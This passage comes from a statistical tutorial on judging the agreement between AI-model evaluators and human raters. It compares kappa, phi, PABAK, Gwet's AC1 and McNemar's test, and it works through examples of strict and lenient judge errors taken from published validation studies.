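| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.15 |

All three judges missed the one run that people flagged. Flags placed at random would usually have missed it too, so kappa is close to zero both for a judge with 3 false alarms and for one with 51. Pi falls as false alarms increase, because its baseline assumes that both raters flag at the average of their two rates. For DeepSeek V3.2 and the human annotators, that average is 13%. Two raters who each flagged 13% of runs at random would have agreed slightly more often than DeepSeek V3.2 and the annotators did.

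### The ceiling on kappa, and phi

A difference in flag rates also limits how high kappa can go. The judge in the running table flags 112 outputs and people flag 20, so at least 92 of the judge's flags must be strict errors. If its flags included all 20 of the human ones, raw agreement would be 90.8% and kappa would be

(0.908 − 0.872) / (1 − 0.872) = 0.28

The maximum kappa for these flag rates is 0.28. A judge that scored every bad output higher than every good one would get this value if it flagged the 112 highest-scoring outputs, and a kappa of 1 if it flagged only the top 20. The low value would be due entirely to the judge's strictness.

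Two vets who examined dogs' eyes for Kowalska and colleagues differed in strictness, which had opposing effects on kappa. Of the 60 left eyes, one vet found 2 unfit for breeding and the other found 7, with 1 in common, so the stricter vet alone found the eye unfit in 6 of their 7 disagreements. Scott's pi is 0.16 and kappa is 0.18, so the difference between the vets raised kappa by 0.02. It also limited kappa to 0.41, which they would have reached if, with the same totals, they had agreed on one more unfit eye.

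Kowalska and colleagues suggest that a large gap between kappa and its maximum may point to examiners' individual tendencies, methods or equipment. If those tendencies include how readily an examiner gives a particular verdict, the gap between the maximum and 1 is more relevant, because the maximum is calculated from each examiner's totals. Kappa falls below that maximum when the examiners don't pick the same eyes as often as their totals allow.

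Dividing kappa by its maximum does not remove the second paradox. In the running table, this gives 0.216 / 0.279 = 0.77. With the errors split 50 to 50, the flag rates are equal, so the maximum is 1 and kappa stays at 0.19. The one-sided judge would appear about four times as good as the balanced one, although both make 100 errors.

Phi also depends on the flag rates, and it is always at least as far from zero as kappa. It is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of verdicts, with a flag counted as 1 and a pass as 0. In machine learning it is called the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Rao and Callison-Burch show that two common rank correlations, Spearman's and Kendall's, also reduce to phi when there are only two verdicts, so a study that reports all of them repeats the same number.

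Their comparison of phi with kappa uses two products:

X = judge's flags × human passes = 112 × 980 = 109,760

Y = human flags × judge's passes = 20 × 888 = 17,760

Kappa and phi have the same numerator, ad − bc, which is 13,760. Kappa divides it by the ordinary average of X and Y, and phi divides it by their geometric mean, the square root of X × Y:

kappa = 13,760 / 63,760 = 0.22

phi = 13,760 / 44,151 = 0.31

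The geometric mean of X and Y never exceeds their ordinary average, and the two means are equal only when X = Y, which happens when the flag rates match. Kappa is therefore at most phi whenever agreement is better than chance. A judge that ranks the outputs correctly but flags a different share of them than people do will have a kappa below its phi.

Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the gap between kappa and phi measures how far the judge's flag rate has drifted from the human one, but the size of the gap also depends on how strongly the verdicts are associated. The flag rates alone determine the ratio of kappa to phi. DeepSeek V3.2 flagged 51 runs and people flagged one, a much greater drift than the 112 against 20 in the running table. Yet its phi is −0.04 and its kappa −0.01, a gap of 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the running table. A small gap can mean that the rates match or that the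 judge's flags are almost unrelated to the human ones.

Phi also shows the second paradox. Phi and kappa are both 0.189 when the 100 errors split evenly, but phi increases more than kappa, to 0.31, when they split 96 to 4.

### Moving one judge's threshold

The formula and the ceiling seem to conflict on whether a difference in flag rates raises or lowers kappa because they hold different things fixed. The formula compares tables with the same joint verdicts and the same number of errors, while the ceiling keeps the flag rates fixed and lets the overlap between the flags vary. Neither describes what happens when an evaluator rewrites a judge's prompt so that the judge flags more readily. That change moves the judge's threshold for flagging but leaves it about as able as before to tell bad outputs from good ones.

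To model this, suppose that the judge gives each output a hidden score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for outputs that people pass and 2 for those that they flag. People flag 10% of outputs. Four thresholds then give the following results, with errors per 1,000 outputs:

| Threshold | Judge's flag rate | Strict errors | Lenient errors | Raw agreement | Kappa | Phi |
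|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.7% | 143 | 16 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | 12.9% | 60 | 31 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 2.0 | 7.0% | 20 | 50 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 2.5 | 3.6% | 6 | 69 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Kappa is highest, at about 0.57, when the judge's threshold is near 1.75. At that threshold, the judge flags 9.6% of outputs, almost the same share as people do. Moving the threshold far in either direction lowers kappa, so a systematic difference in strictness reduces it here.

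This is consistent with Byrt, Bishop and Carlin's formula. When the threshold drops from 1.75 to 1, errors rise from 76 to 159 per 1,000, and Scott's pi, which leaves out the bias term, falls from 0.57 to 0.42. The bias term adds 0.02, bringing kappa to 0.44. The one-sidedness of the errors still raises kappa, but by far less than the extra errors lower it.

Some evidence suggests that prompts do move a model's threshold more than its discrimination. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 language models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. They counted the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm, then calculated two measures from signal detection theory:

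discriminability d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, and a lower criterion means a model refuses more readily. The kind of prompt explained about 29% of the variation in the criterion that the other factors left unexplained, and 8% of the equivalent variation in discriminability. The criterion averaged 0.30 when prompts told the models to refuse and 0.55 when prompts told them to answer, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. The three strongest models were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so their individual figures are rough.

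In the example above, d′ is 2 and the criterion is the threshold minus 1. The difference Gupta and Tanwisuth found would correspond to a threshold of 1.30 instead of 1.55, and a kappa of 0.52 instead of 0.56. Their models were deciding whether to refuse requests, not judging other models' outputs, so their result supports the example only by analogy. It does suggest that changing the wording will often affect kappa less than the most extreme cases in the table.

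### Strict and lenient errors at the same raw agreement

The threshold of 2.5 produces 75 errors per 1,000 outputs, almost the same number as the threshold of 1.75, but kappa is 0.42 at 2.5 and 0.57 at 1.75. Nearly all the errors at 2.5 are lenient, and lenient errors lower kappa more than strict ones when flags are rare.

Fixing raw agreement at 90% and changing only the direction of the errors makes the effect plain:

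| Base rate | All errors strict | Errors split evenly | All errors lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When people label 10% of outputs as bad, two judges can each agree with them on 90% of outputs but make opposite errors. A judge whose errors are all lenient misses every bad output and flags nothing, so its kappa is 0. One whose errors are all strict flags every bad output, along with an equal number of good ones.

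The reason is in the disagreement expected by chance, since kappa is 1 minus the ratio of actual to expected disagreement. If people flag a share h of the outputs and the judge flags a share f, then

expected disagreement = h + f(1 − 2h)

Let h be the share of items the human flags and f the share the judge flags. When h is below one half, the disagreement expected by chance grows with f, so a judge that flags more can make the same number of errors and have a higher kappa. When h is exactly one half, kappa depends on raw agreement alone. Above one half the effect reverses. If the human flags 90% of items and the judge gets 10% of all items wrong, kappa is 0 when every error is an extra flag and 0.62 when every error is a missed flag.

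In Byrt, Bishop and Carlin's formula, most of this effect comes through the prevalence index (PI). At a base rate of 10%, going from evenly split errors to strict-only errors changes PI from −0.80 to −0.70, which raises kappa from 0.44 to 0.61. The bias index (BI) contributes less than 0.01. Someone who reads PI as a property of the outputs would attribute this rise to prevalence, although only the judge changed.

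Kowalska and colleagues found the same dependence by simulation. They held agreement at 88% and varied the split of disagreements between 6 to 1, 1 to 6 and 3 to 4. Changing the split shifted the whole curve of kappa against prevalence sideways, and it had the least effect where the two verdicts were equally common.

In the running sample, people flag 20 of 1,000 outputs. A judge that made 100 errors, all by flagging good outputs, would have a kappa of 0.26. If it instead missed all 20 bad outputs and flagged 80 good ones, its kappa would be −0.03. When failures are rare, the stricter of two judges with equal raw agreement therefore gets the higher kappa. An evaluator may want this, since the stricter judge finds more of the failures, but the higher kappa doesn't show that the judge is unbiased.

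### When a systematic difference explains a low kappa

Whether a judge's systematic errors cause its low kappa depends on the alternative being compared. Kappa would be even lower if the judge made the same number of errors but split them more evenly between false positives and false negatives, with the same number of agreed positives and agreed negatives, so in that comparison the imbalance does not explain the low kappa. Systematic errors can be the cause if the alternative is the same judge with a better threshold.

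For the running judge, this second comparison requires an assumption, because a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 describe its behaviour at only one threshold. If its scores are normally distributed with equal spread for good and bad outputs, as in the example, its discriminability is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. If its threshold were raised until it flagged 2% of outputs, as people do, it would flag about 9 of the 20 bad outputs and 11 good ones. Raw agreement would be 97.8% and kappa 0.43. On that assumption, the judge's strictness lowers its kappa on this sample by about half.

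The judge's threshold lowers kappa this much only because flags are rare. At a base rate of 50%, its kappa would be 0.70 with the present threshold and 0.71 with the best possible one. Both the threshold and the rarity of flags therefore contribute to the judge's low kappa of 0.22 on this sample. With the same discrimination and a matched threshold, it would still reach only 0.43. Raising the threshold would also reduce sensitivity from 80% to 44%, so an evaluator who wants to find failures might prefer the present threshold despite its lower kappa.

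One-sided errors alone are not enough evidence to blame a low kappa on strictness. In the running table, the one-sidedness itself raises kappa by 0.027, the difference between kappa and pi. Strictness is also the wrong explanation when the judge cannot tell the two kinds of output apart, because then no threshold would raise kappa much above zero. The paper on the environmental-justice system attributes its agreement figures largely to differing label rates. To support that, it would need to show that the same judges agree better with people after a change of threshold.

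Do and colleagues, who blame the rare label instead, also read the judges' reasoning and found that, across the metrics, most disagreements came from runs with exceptionally long logs. They suggest that judges lose track of cumulative resource use as the log grows. If so, the judges are poor at recognising violations in long runs, which would lower kappa even if violations were common and the judges flagged them as often as people did.

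## The strict-to-lenient ratio

The simplest measure of a judge's direction of error divides its strict errors by its lenient ones:

strict-to-lenient ratio = b / c

In the running table, the ratio is 96 / 4, or 24. It is above 1 when the judge flags more outputs than people do (positive bias index, BI), below 1 when the judge flags fewer (negative BI), and exactly 1 when the flag rates match.

A lopsided ratio can go with a high kappa. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions about South Korean fire-safety regulations. GPT-4o graded the answers as correct or incorrect by comparing them with official replies from the national fire agency, and two of the researchers also rated answers. GPT-4o and the human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. Only GPT-4o marked a further 10.8% as incorrect, and only the human raters marked the other 0.9% as incorrect.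 The ratio is 12, but kappa calculated from these figures is 0.74. Chae and colleagues found that most strict errors occurred when GPT-4o penalised an answer for giving more detail than a brief official reply.

A strict error, in which the judge withholds credit that a human rater gives, is a "false negative" when "correct" is the positive verdict. In *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, a "false positive" is a lenient error, in which the judge gives credit that a human rater withholds. The words "strict" and "lenient" keep their meaning whichever verdict a study counts as positive.

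### An odds ratio for matched pairs

The ratio b / c has a longer history in studies of matched pairs. *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals* (Fay, 2020) gives the example of pairs of twins in which one twin receives a treatment and both then take a test. Pairs in which both twins pass or both fail give no evidence about whether the treatment helps, so the analysis uses only the pairs with different results. In a validation study, each pair consists of the judge's verdict and the human verdict on one output.

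Fay's derivation carries over directly. Let p be the probability that the judge flags a particular output and q the probability that the human reference flags it. Both vary from output to output, but suppose that the judge's odds of flagging are always the same multiple, r, of the human odds:

p / (1 − p) = r × q / (1 − q)

If the two verdicts on an output are independent of each other, the judge alone flags it with probability p(1 − q), and the human reference alone flags it with probability q(1 − p). When exactly one of them flags it, the odds that it was the judge are

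p(1 − q) / [q(1 − p)] = r

Every disagreement has the same probability of being strict, r / (1 + r), however bad the output is. The maximum-likelihood estimate of r is b / c. Under this model, the odds that the judge in the running example flags any given output are about 24 times the human odds.

This is much larger than the ratio of the flag rates, which is 112 / 20, or 5.6. *McNemar Chi-square and Exact test for Matched Pairs*, a help page for the statistics program StatsDirect, describes b / c as an estimate of relative risk, a term that usually means the ratio of the two rates. b / c equals that ratio only if the raters share no flags or b equals c.

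The model also fits badly with treating the human reference as correct. If each output is either good or bad and the human verdict records which, q is always 0 or 1. The human odds are then zero or infinite, so no single multiple can link them to the judge's odds. The odds-ratio interpretation suits two fallible raters who might each have given a different verdict on another day. With a fixed reference, 24 only summarizes two counts.

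### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published a test in 1947 of whether such disagreements are balanced. If the judge and the human reference have the same underlying flag rate, a disagreement is as likely to be strict as lenient, so b behaves like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

Q = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 92² / 100 = 84.6

If the flag rates were equal, Q would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of large samples, so the running judge is clearly stricter than the human reference. The formula leaves out joint flags and joint passes, but Q still grows with sample size if the proportions stay the same, because it also equals n × BI² / (1 − p_o). A sample ten times as large would then give a Q ten times as large. A big enough study can therefore detect a difference in flag rates that is too small to matter.

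The exact version of the test adds up the coin-toss probabilities of 4 or fewer lenient errors among 100 errors. Doubling the sum, to allow for an imbalance in either direction, gives a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻²⁴.

The choice of version of the test matters only when disagreements are few. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes 161 patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, assessed for their response to treatment before and after a further course of therapy. Sixteen gained a complete response and 6 lost one. The chi-squared version, which uses Q, gives a p-value of 0.033, and the exact version gives 0.053.

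Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each version would wrongly report a difference at the usual 5% threshold, using 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The exact test did so in 2.0% of samples on average, so it is needlessly cautious. The chi-squared version averaged 4.3% but exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. They recommend a compromise, the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its error rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. For the myeloma patients, it gives a p-value of 0.035.

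*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses McNemar's test for a different purpose, to compare ways of prompting an AI judge on 400 items from MT-Bench. The test compares the number of items that only the baseline prompt got right with the number that only the new prompt got right. A significant result therefore shows which prompt is more accurate, not which is stricter.

The paper estimates that the test needs about 40 to 50 disagreements to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, which is right if the true split is about 70 to 30. By the same calculation, the test needs about 70 disagreements if the true ratio is 2 and about 30 if it is 3. A judge that agrees with people on 90% of outputs would produce 70 disagreements in a sample of about 700.

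Many validation samples are smaller than that. Santos and colleagues checked their judge, the Portuguese-language model Sabiá-4, on 200 grading criteria. They report that its errors were mostly lenient but don't give the number of each kind. The judge agreed with one of the two human raters on 89.5% of the criteria, which leaves 21 disagreements. At least 16 of the 21 would have to be lenient for the exact test to reach significance.

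### The interval, small counts and zeros

A confidence interval for the ratio starts from the share of disagreements that are strict, which is 96 of 100 in the running table. The lower limit is the true share at which 96 or more strict errors would occur in only 2.5% of samples, and the upper limit is the share at which 96 or fewer would. These limits, known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, are 0.901 and 0.989. Dividing each by one minus itself turns it into a ratio:

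0.901 / 0.099 = 9.1 and 0.989 / 0.011 = 90

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 9 to 90. Fay's R package *exact2x2* uses this method by default for paired data. The interval is wide because the ratio depends on only 4 lenient errors. If 3 of the 100 disagreements were lenient errors, the ratio would be 32, and if only 1 were, it would be 99.

The same method gives these intervals for other pairs of counts:

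| Strict errors | Lenient errors | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.1 to 118 |
| 200 | 100 | 2 | 1.6 to 2.6 |
| 100 | 0 | undefined | 27 upwards |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 to 2.4 |

The top two rows have the same ratio, but 3 disagreements are compatible with a strong lean in either direction and 300 are not. The ratio also doesn't show how often the raters disagree. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, raw agreement would be 99.7% in the top row and 70% in the second.

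The ratio is undefined for a judge with no lenient errors, because the formula divides by zero. The interval still has a lower limit, and the share of disagreements that are strict, b / (b + c), is defined as long as the raters disagree at least once. The bottom row comes from *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, where the judge passed all 105 responses and the author flagged three. Three disagreements are too few to establish that the judge errs more often in one direction, and the exact p-value is 0.25.

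### Why the ratio depends on the base rate

Strict errors can occur only on outputs that people pass, and lenient errors only on outputs that people flag. Let h be the base rate, FPR the share of human-passed outputs that the judge flags (1 − specificity) and FNR the share of human-flagged outputs that it passes (1 − sensitivity). Then

b = FPR × (1 − h) × n

c = FNR × h × n

and dividing one by the other gives

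b / c = [FPR × (1 − h)] / [FNR × h]

The factor (1 − h) / h is the number of good outputs for each bad one. At a base rate of 10% it is 9, so a judge that gets 10% of good outputs and 10% of bad outputs wrong makes 9 strict errors for every lenient one. The two error rates are equal, so the imbalance comes entirely from the larger number of good outputs.

The running judge misses 20% of the outputs that people flag and wrongly flags 10% of those they pass. A bad output is thus twice as likely to get the wrong verdict as a good one. The sample contains 49 good outputs for each bad one, however, which turns a ratio of error rates of about 0.49 into a strict-to-lenient ratio of 24. If both judges kept their error rates while the base rate changed, their ratios would be:

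| Base rate | Judge with 10% error rates | Running judge |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 24 |
| 5% | 19 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4 |
| 20% | 4 | 2.0 |
| 33% | 2 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 |

This can mislead an evaluator who collects extra failures to balance the validation sample. With 500 bad outputs and 500 good ones, the judge in the running example would make about 49 strict errors and 100 lenient ones. McNemar's test would be highly significant (Q = 17.5), this time in the lenient direction. If the evaluator responded by lowering the judge's threshold for flagging, the judge would do worse on ordinary outputs, where it already flags far more than people do.

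"Strict" therefore has two meanings, and the running judge is strict in only one of them. It flags more outputs than people do, which is what the ratio and McNemar's test measure. But the criterion from signal detection theory, which is zero when the two error rates are equal and negative for a judge that flags more readily, is

−½ [z(0.80) + z(0.098)] = −½ (0.84 − 1.29) = 0.23

By that measure the judge is slightly reluctant to flag.

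The same problem arises in research on the fairness of algorithms that predict parole failure. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) defines "treatment equality" as an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives in each group, such as men and women. In one of its made-up examples, the algorithm misses 40% of the people who fail and wrongly predicts failure for 50% of those who succeed, in both groups. Among 900 women, 500 of whom fail, it makes 200 errors of each kind. Among 2,200 men, 1,000 of whom fail, it makes 600 false positives and 400 false negatives. There are 1.5 false positives per false negative for men and 1.0 for women, although both groups have the same false negative and false positive rates.

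### GPT-5.5 and a stricter clinician

When people flag about half of the outputs, the ratio is close to the ratio of the error rates and does show which way a judge leans. Afrasyab (2026) provides such a case in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, which uses conversations from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, with the second half of the user's last message deleted. A response passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a clarifying question, and was flagged if it gave a confident answer anyway.

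Four language models judged the responses. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is a physician himself, then rated 50 of them without knowing which model had written each one or how the judges had rated it. The judge GPT-5.5 passed 84% of the 50 responses, and the stricter clinician passed 52%. GPT-5.5 made 17 lenient errors and 1 strict error against that clinician, which is enough to rebuild the whole table:

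| | Clinician flags | Clinician passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 flags | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 passes | 17 | 25 | 42 |
| Total | 24 | 26 | 50 |

Raw agreement is 32 / 50, or 0.64. Chance agreement is (8 × 24 + 42 × 26) / 50², or 0.514, so

kappa = (0.640 − 0.514) / (1 − 0.514) = 0.26

If the 18 errors had split 9 to 9, each rater would have flagged 16 responses, chance agreement would have been 0.565, and kappa would have been 0.17. Kappa is therefore 0.09 higher because the errors are one-sided. This effect is more than three times as large as in the running table because errors make up a larger share of the responses here.

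The strict-to-lenient ratio is 1/17, or 0.06, meaning 17 lenient errors for each strict one. The exact p-value is 0.00014, and the interval for the lenient-to-strict ratio runs from 2.7 to 710. Both calculations assume that the disagreements are independent, but the 50 responses came from only 33 prompts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests. Afrasyab allowed for this by resampling whole prompts, and found that GPT-5.5's pass rate exceeded the clinician's by 32 percentage points, with an interval of 18 to 46. The judge is clearly more lenient than this clinician, but the data are consistent with a true lenient-to-strict ratio of either 3 or 300.

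GPT-5.5 passed 71% of the responses that the clinician flagged and flagged 4% of those that the clinician passed, so it is lenient in both senses. Yet with the same error rates and a base rate of 2%, it would make about 38 strict errors and 14 lenient ones per 1,000 responses. A judge that misses most bad responses would then have a ratio of 2.7 and look strict. (The 4% rests on a single error, so this figure is rough.)

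The study also offers a way to check whether leniency was holding kappa down, because Afrasyab combined the four judges' verdicts under stricter and stricter rules:

| A response passes if | Lenient errors | Strict errors | Kappa with the stricter clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least two judges pass it | 16 | 1 | 0.30 |
| at least three judges pass it | 12 | 3 | 0.39 |
| all four judges pass it | 8 | 3 | 0.56 |

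Tightening the rule removed eight lenient errors and added two strict ones, so in this case changing the threshold brought the same judges closer to the clinician. With 50 responses, the intervals for the three kappas overlap heavily, and Afrasyab treats the comparison as exploratory.

### Four judges against the consensus

Afrasyab also compared each judge with the majority verdict of the three human raters, who together flagged 23 of the 50 responses. The intervals and p-values below come from the exact method, with the ratio again inverted:

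| Judge | Lenient errors | Strict errors | Lenient per strict | 95% interval | Exact p | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 2.5 to 671 | 0.0003 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 3 | 5.3 | 1.5 to 29 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 3 | 4 | 1.1 to 22 | 0.035 | 0.38 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.7 to 11 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

All four judges made more lenient errors than strict ones, but Grok 4.3's split of 10 to 4 could easily be chance. The shared lean toward leniency is also weaker evidence than four separate studies would be, because the judges rated the same responses and tended to agree with each other.

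GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each passed 16 responses that the consensus flagged. The ratio makes GPT-5.5 look three times as lenient, but only because Claude Opus 4.8 made two more strict errors. Those errors lower Claude Opus 4.8's raw agreement from 66% to 62% and its kappa from 0.28 to 0.20, but they also bring its ratio closer to 1, so a judge can appear less biased by making more mistakes. The difference in flag rates is less sensitive to these errors. GPT-5.5 flagged 30 percentage points fewer responses than the consensus, and Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 26 points fewer.

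The consensus also leans toward the stricter clinician. Afrasyab's verdicts matched that clinician's on 47 of 50 responses, so the two of them usually decided the majority, and the judges look less lenient when compared with the other clinician. Some of the lenient errors may also be due more to the test than to the judges. Afrasyab's audit found that 14 of the 33 shortened prompts could still be answered, and that 7 were administrative or rewriting tasks for which expressing uncertainty was not the right standard. But the gap was wider without those prompts. On the 28 responses to clinical questions that lacked necessary information, the judges' average pass rate was 29 points above the consensus, compared with 21 points on all 50.

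## Other agreement statistics and what they hide

Many validation studies report another agreement statistic alongside or instead of kappa, usually because kappa falls when one verdict is rare. On the running table, the common alternatives range from 0.19 to 0.89. The table below gives their values in four cases: the running judge, the running table with its 96 strict and 4 lenient errors swapped, a judge that passes all 1,000 outputs, and the running judge with the same error rates on a sample where people flag half the outputs.

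| Statistic | Running judge | Errors exchanged | Passes everything | Base rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.70 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.70 |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

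At a base rate of 50%, kappa and four of the alternatives are all 0.70, so the choice among them matters mainly when one verdict is rare. Only Youden's J and balanced accuracy change when the numbers of false positives and false negatives are swapped.

### PABAK

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, along with their prevalence and bias indices. It is their formula for kappa with both indices set to zero:

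PABAK = 2p_o − 1 = 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80

The running judge's prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is 0.80, which is the kappa of a table with 450 joint flags, 450 joint passes and 50 errors of each kind. PABAK depends only on raw agreement, so it ranks judges in the same order. A judge that passes everything has higher raw agreement than the running judge, so it also gets a higher PABAK.

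*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of AI judges, leaves kappa out of its main validation table because its samples are deliberately skewed towards one answer. It reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead. All three would also be high for an annotator who gave the expected answer every time, so they are weak evidence that the annotators could recognise the exceptions.

### Gwet's AC1

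Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, uses a different model of chance, which assumes that each rater knows the right verdict for some items and tosses a fair coin for the others. Chance agreement occurs when the raters agree and at least one of them has guessed. Raters agree on half of the items that involve a guess, so chance agreement is half the share of such items.

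The data do not reveal that share. Gwet approximates it by 4p(1 − p), where p is the average of the two flag rates. This is the variance of a verdict divided by the largest variance it could have, which it reaches when both verdicts are equally common. The result is

AC1 = [p_o − 2p(1 − p)] / [1 − 2p(1 − p)]

For the running table, p is 0.066 and 4p(1 − p) is 0.247. On this estimate, at least one rater guessed on 247 of the 1,000 outputs, and the two agreed by chance on half of those, or 123, compared with 872 under kappa's chance term. AC1 is therefore (0.900 − 0.123) / (1 − 0.123) = 0.89.

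*Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, explains the motive. Raters classify "textbook" cases with little error and guess only on hard ones.

Gwet's 2008 paper gives an example in which two raters classify 125 participants. Both classify 118 as positive. Of the other 7, one rater classifies 2 as negative and the other classifies the remaining 5 as negative, so they never agree on a negative case. Raw agreement is 94.4% and AC1 is 0.94, but Scott's pi is −0.03. Gwet expects raters like these to be considered highly reliable, but anyone who needs to find the negative cases would trust pi more.

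The estimate of guessing is also questionable. Gwet reasons that an even split of verdicts suggests guessing when the true prevalence is very high or very low. But the formula uses only the raters' verdicts, not the true prevalence. If half of the outputs are bad and both raters judge every output correctly, 4p(1 − p) equals 1, which would mean that at least one rater guessed on every output.

### The case against AC1 as a substitute

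Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two independent raters with the same flag rate disagree. In the running table, two raters who each flagged 6.6% of outputs at random would disagree on 12.3% and agree on 87.7%. Scott's pi uses the 87.7% as its baseline for chance agreement, while AC1 uses the 12.3%.

At a fixed raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as one verdict becomes rarer, whereas kappa falls. Vach and Gerke describe two raters who each classify 90% of items as positive but never classify the same item as negative. They agree on 80% of items, and AC1 is 0.76 while kappa is −0.11.

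In the running sample, a judge that picked its 112 flags at random would agree with people on about 87.2% of outputs, which gives an AC1 of 0.85. The real judge's AC1 is 0.89, so most of it comes from the rarity of flags and little from the judge's ability to find them.

Vach and Gerke also reject the claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Gwet measured bias as distance from a "true" reliability derived from the guessing model that AC1 is based on, so AC1 was bound to do well. Vach and Gerke conclude that researchers should not apply the Landis and Koch labels to AC1, though they leave open a separate role for it with its own scale.

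There are two reasonable arguments for AC1. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa, which is an advantage when samples are small. AC1 is also defined when both raters give every item the same verdict. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 14 of 14 models on one attribute, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.00. If every score was the same, kappa is 0/0, which is undefined, and AC1 is 1. But an AC1 of 1 is no evidence that the raters could have recognised a case that deserved a different score.

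Use of AC1 has grown quickly. Vach and Gerke counted 3 citations of Gwet's 2008 paper in 2010 and 160 in 2021, and attribute part of the growth to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of personality-disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote. Some researchers now use AC1 as their main measure. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) does so for AI judgements of search results because kappa drops towards zero in groups where nearly every document has the same label. The study treats it as an advantage that AC1 takes its baseline from disagreement.

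*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tests LLM judges of chatbot replies to users with psychosis. It uses kappa instead of the F1 score, which is the same statistic as positive agreement, on the grounds that kappa handles imbalanced labels well.

The labels that Vach and Gerke warn against are still in use. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a video understanding benchmark, describes its AC1 values as substantial to near-perfect on the Landis and Koch scale. For its surgery videos, two annotators agreed on 83% of quality checks and AC1 was 0.782. If each check had two possible verdicts, those figures imply a kappa of at most about 0.36, which is "fair" on the same scale.

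### AC1 and kappa on the same labels

Before starting the study in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) decided to report AC1 beside kappa, so the results could not have influenced the choice. The study uses tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle simulated airline and retail customers. Two people read 120 conversations and judged, among other things, whether the agent had followed the company's policy.

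| Policy compliance | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.650 | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| Second round | 0.742 | 0.306 | 0.595 |

Between the rounds, the annotators met once and agreed to judge compliance by the final state of a conversation, ignoring missteps that the agent had corrected. They then independently relabelled all 120 conversations. AC1 nearly doubled, while kappa fell slightly.

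The only counts that fit the second round are 76 conversations that both annotators found compliant, 13 that both found non-compliant, and 31 on which they disagreed. In the first round they disagreed on 42 but agreed on at least 30 violations, so positive agreement on violations fell from at least 0.59 to 0.46. The new rule increased overall agreement mostly because both annotators called more conversations compliant, which also raises AC1. Kappa better reflects whether they could identify the same violations.

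Neither statistic shows that one annotator found 37 violations and the other 20. Of the 31 disagreements, 24 were violations that only the stricter annotator found. A split this uneven would arise by chance about 3 times in 1,000 if the two were equally strict.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if someone pooled all the verdicts and dealt them out at random:

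alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

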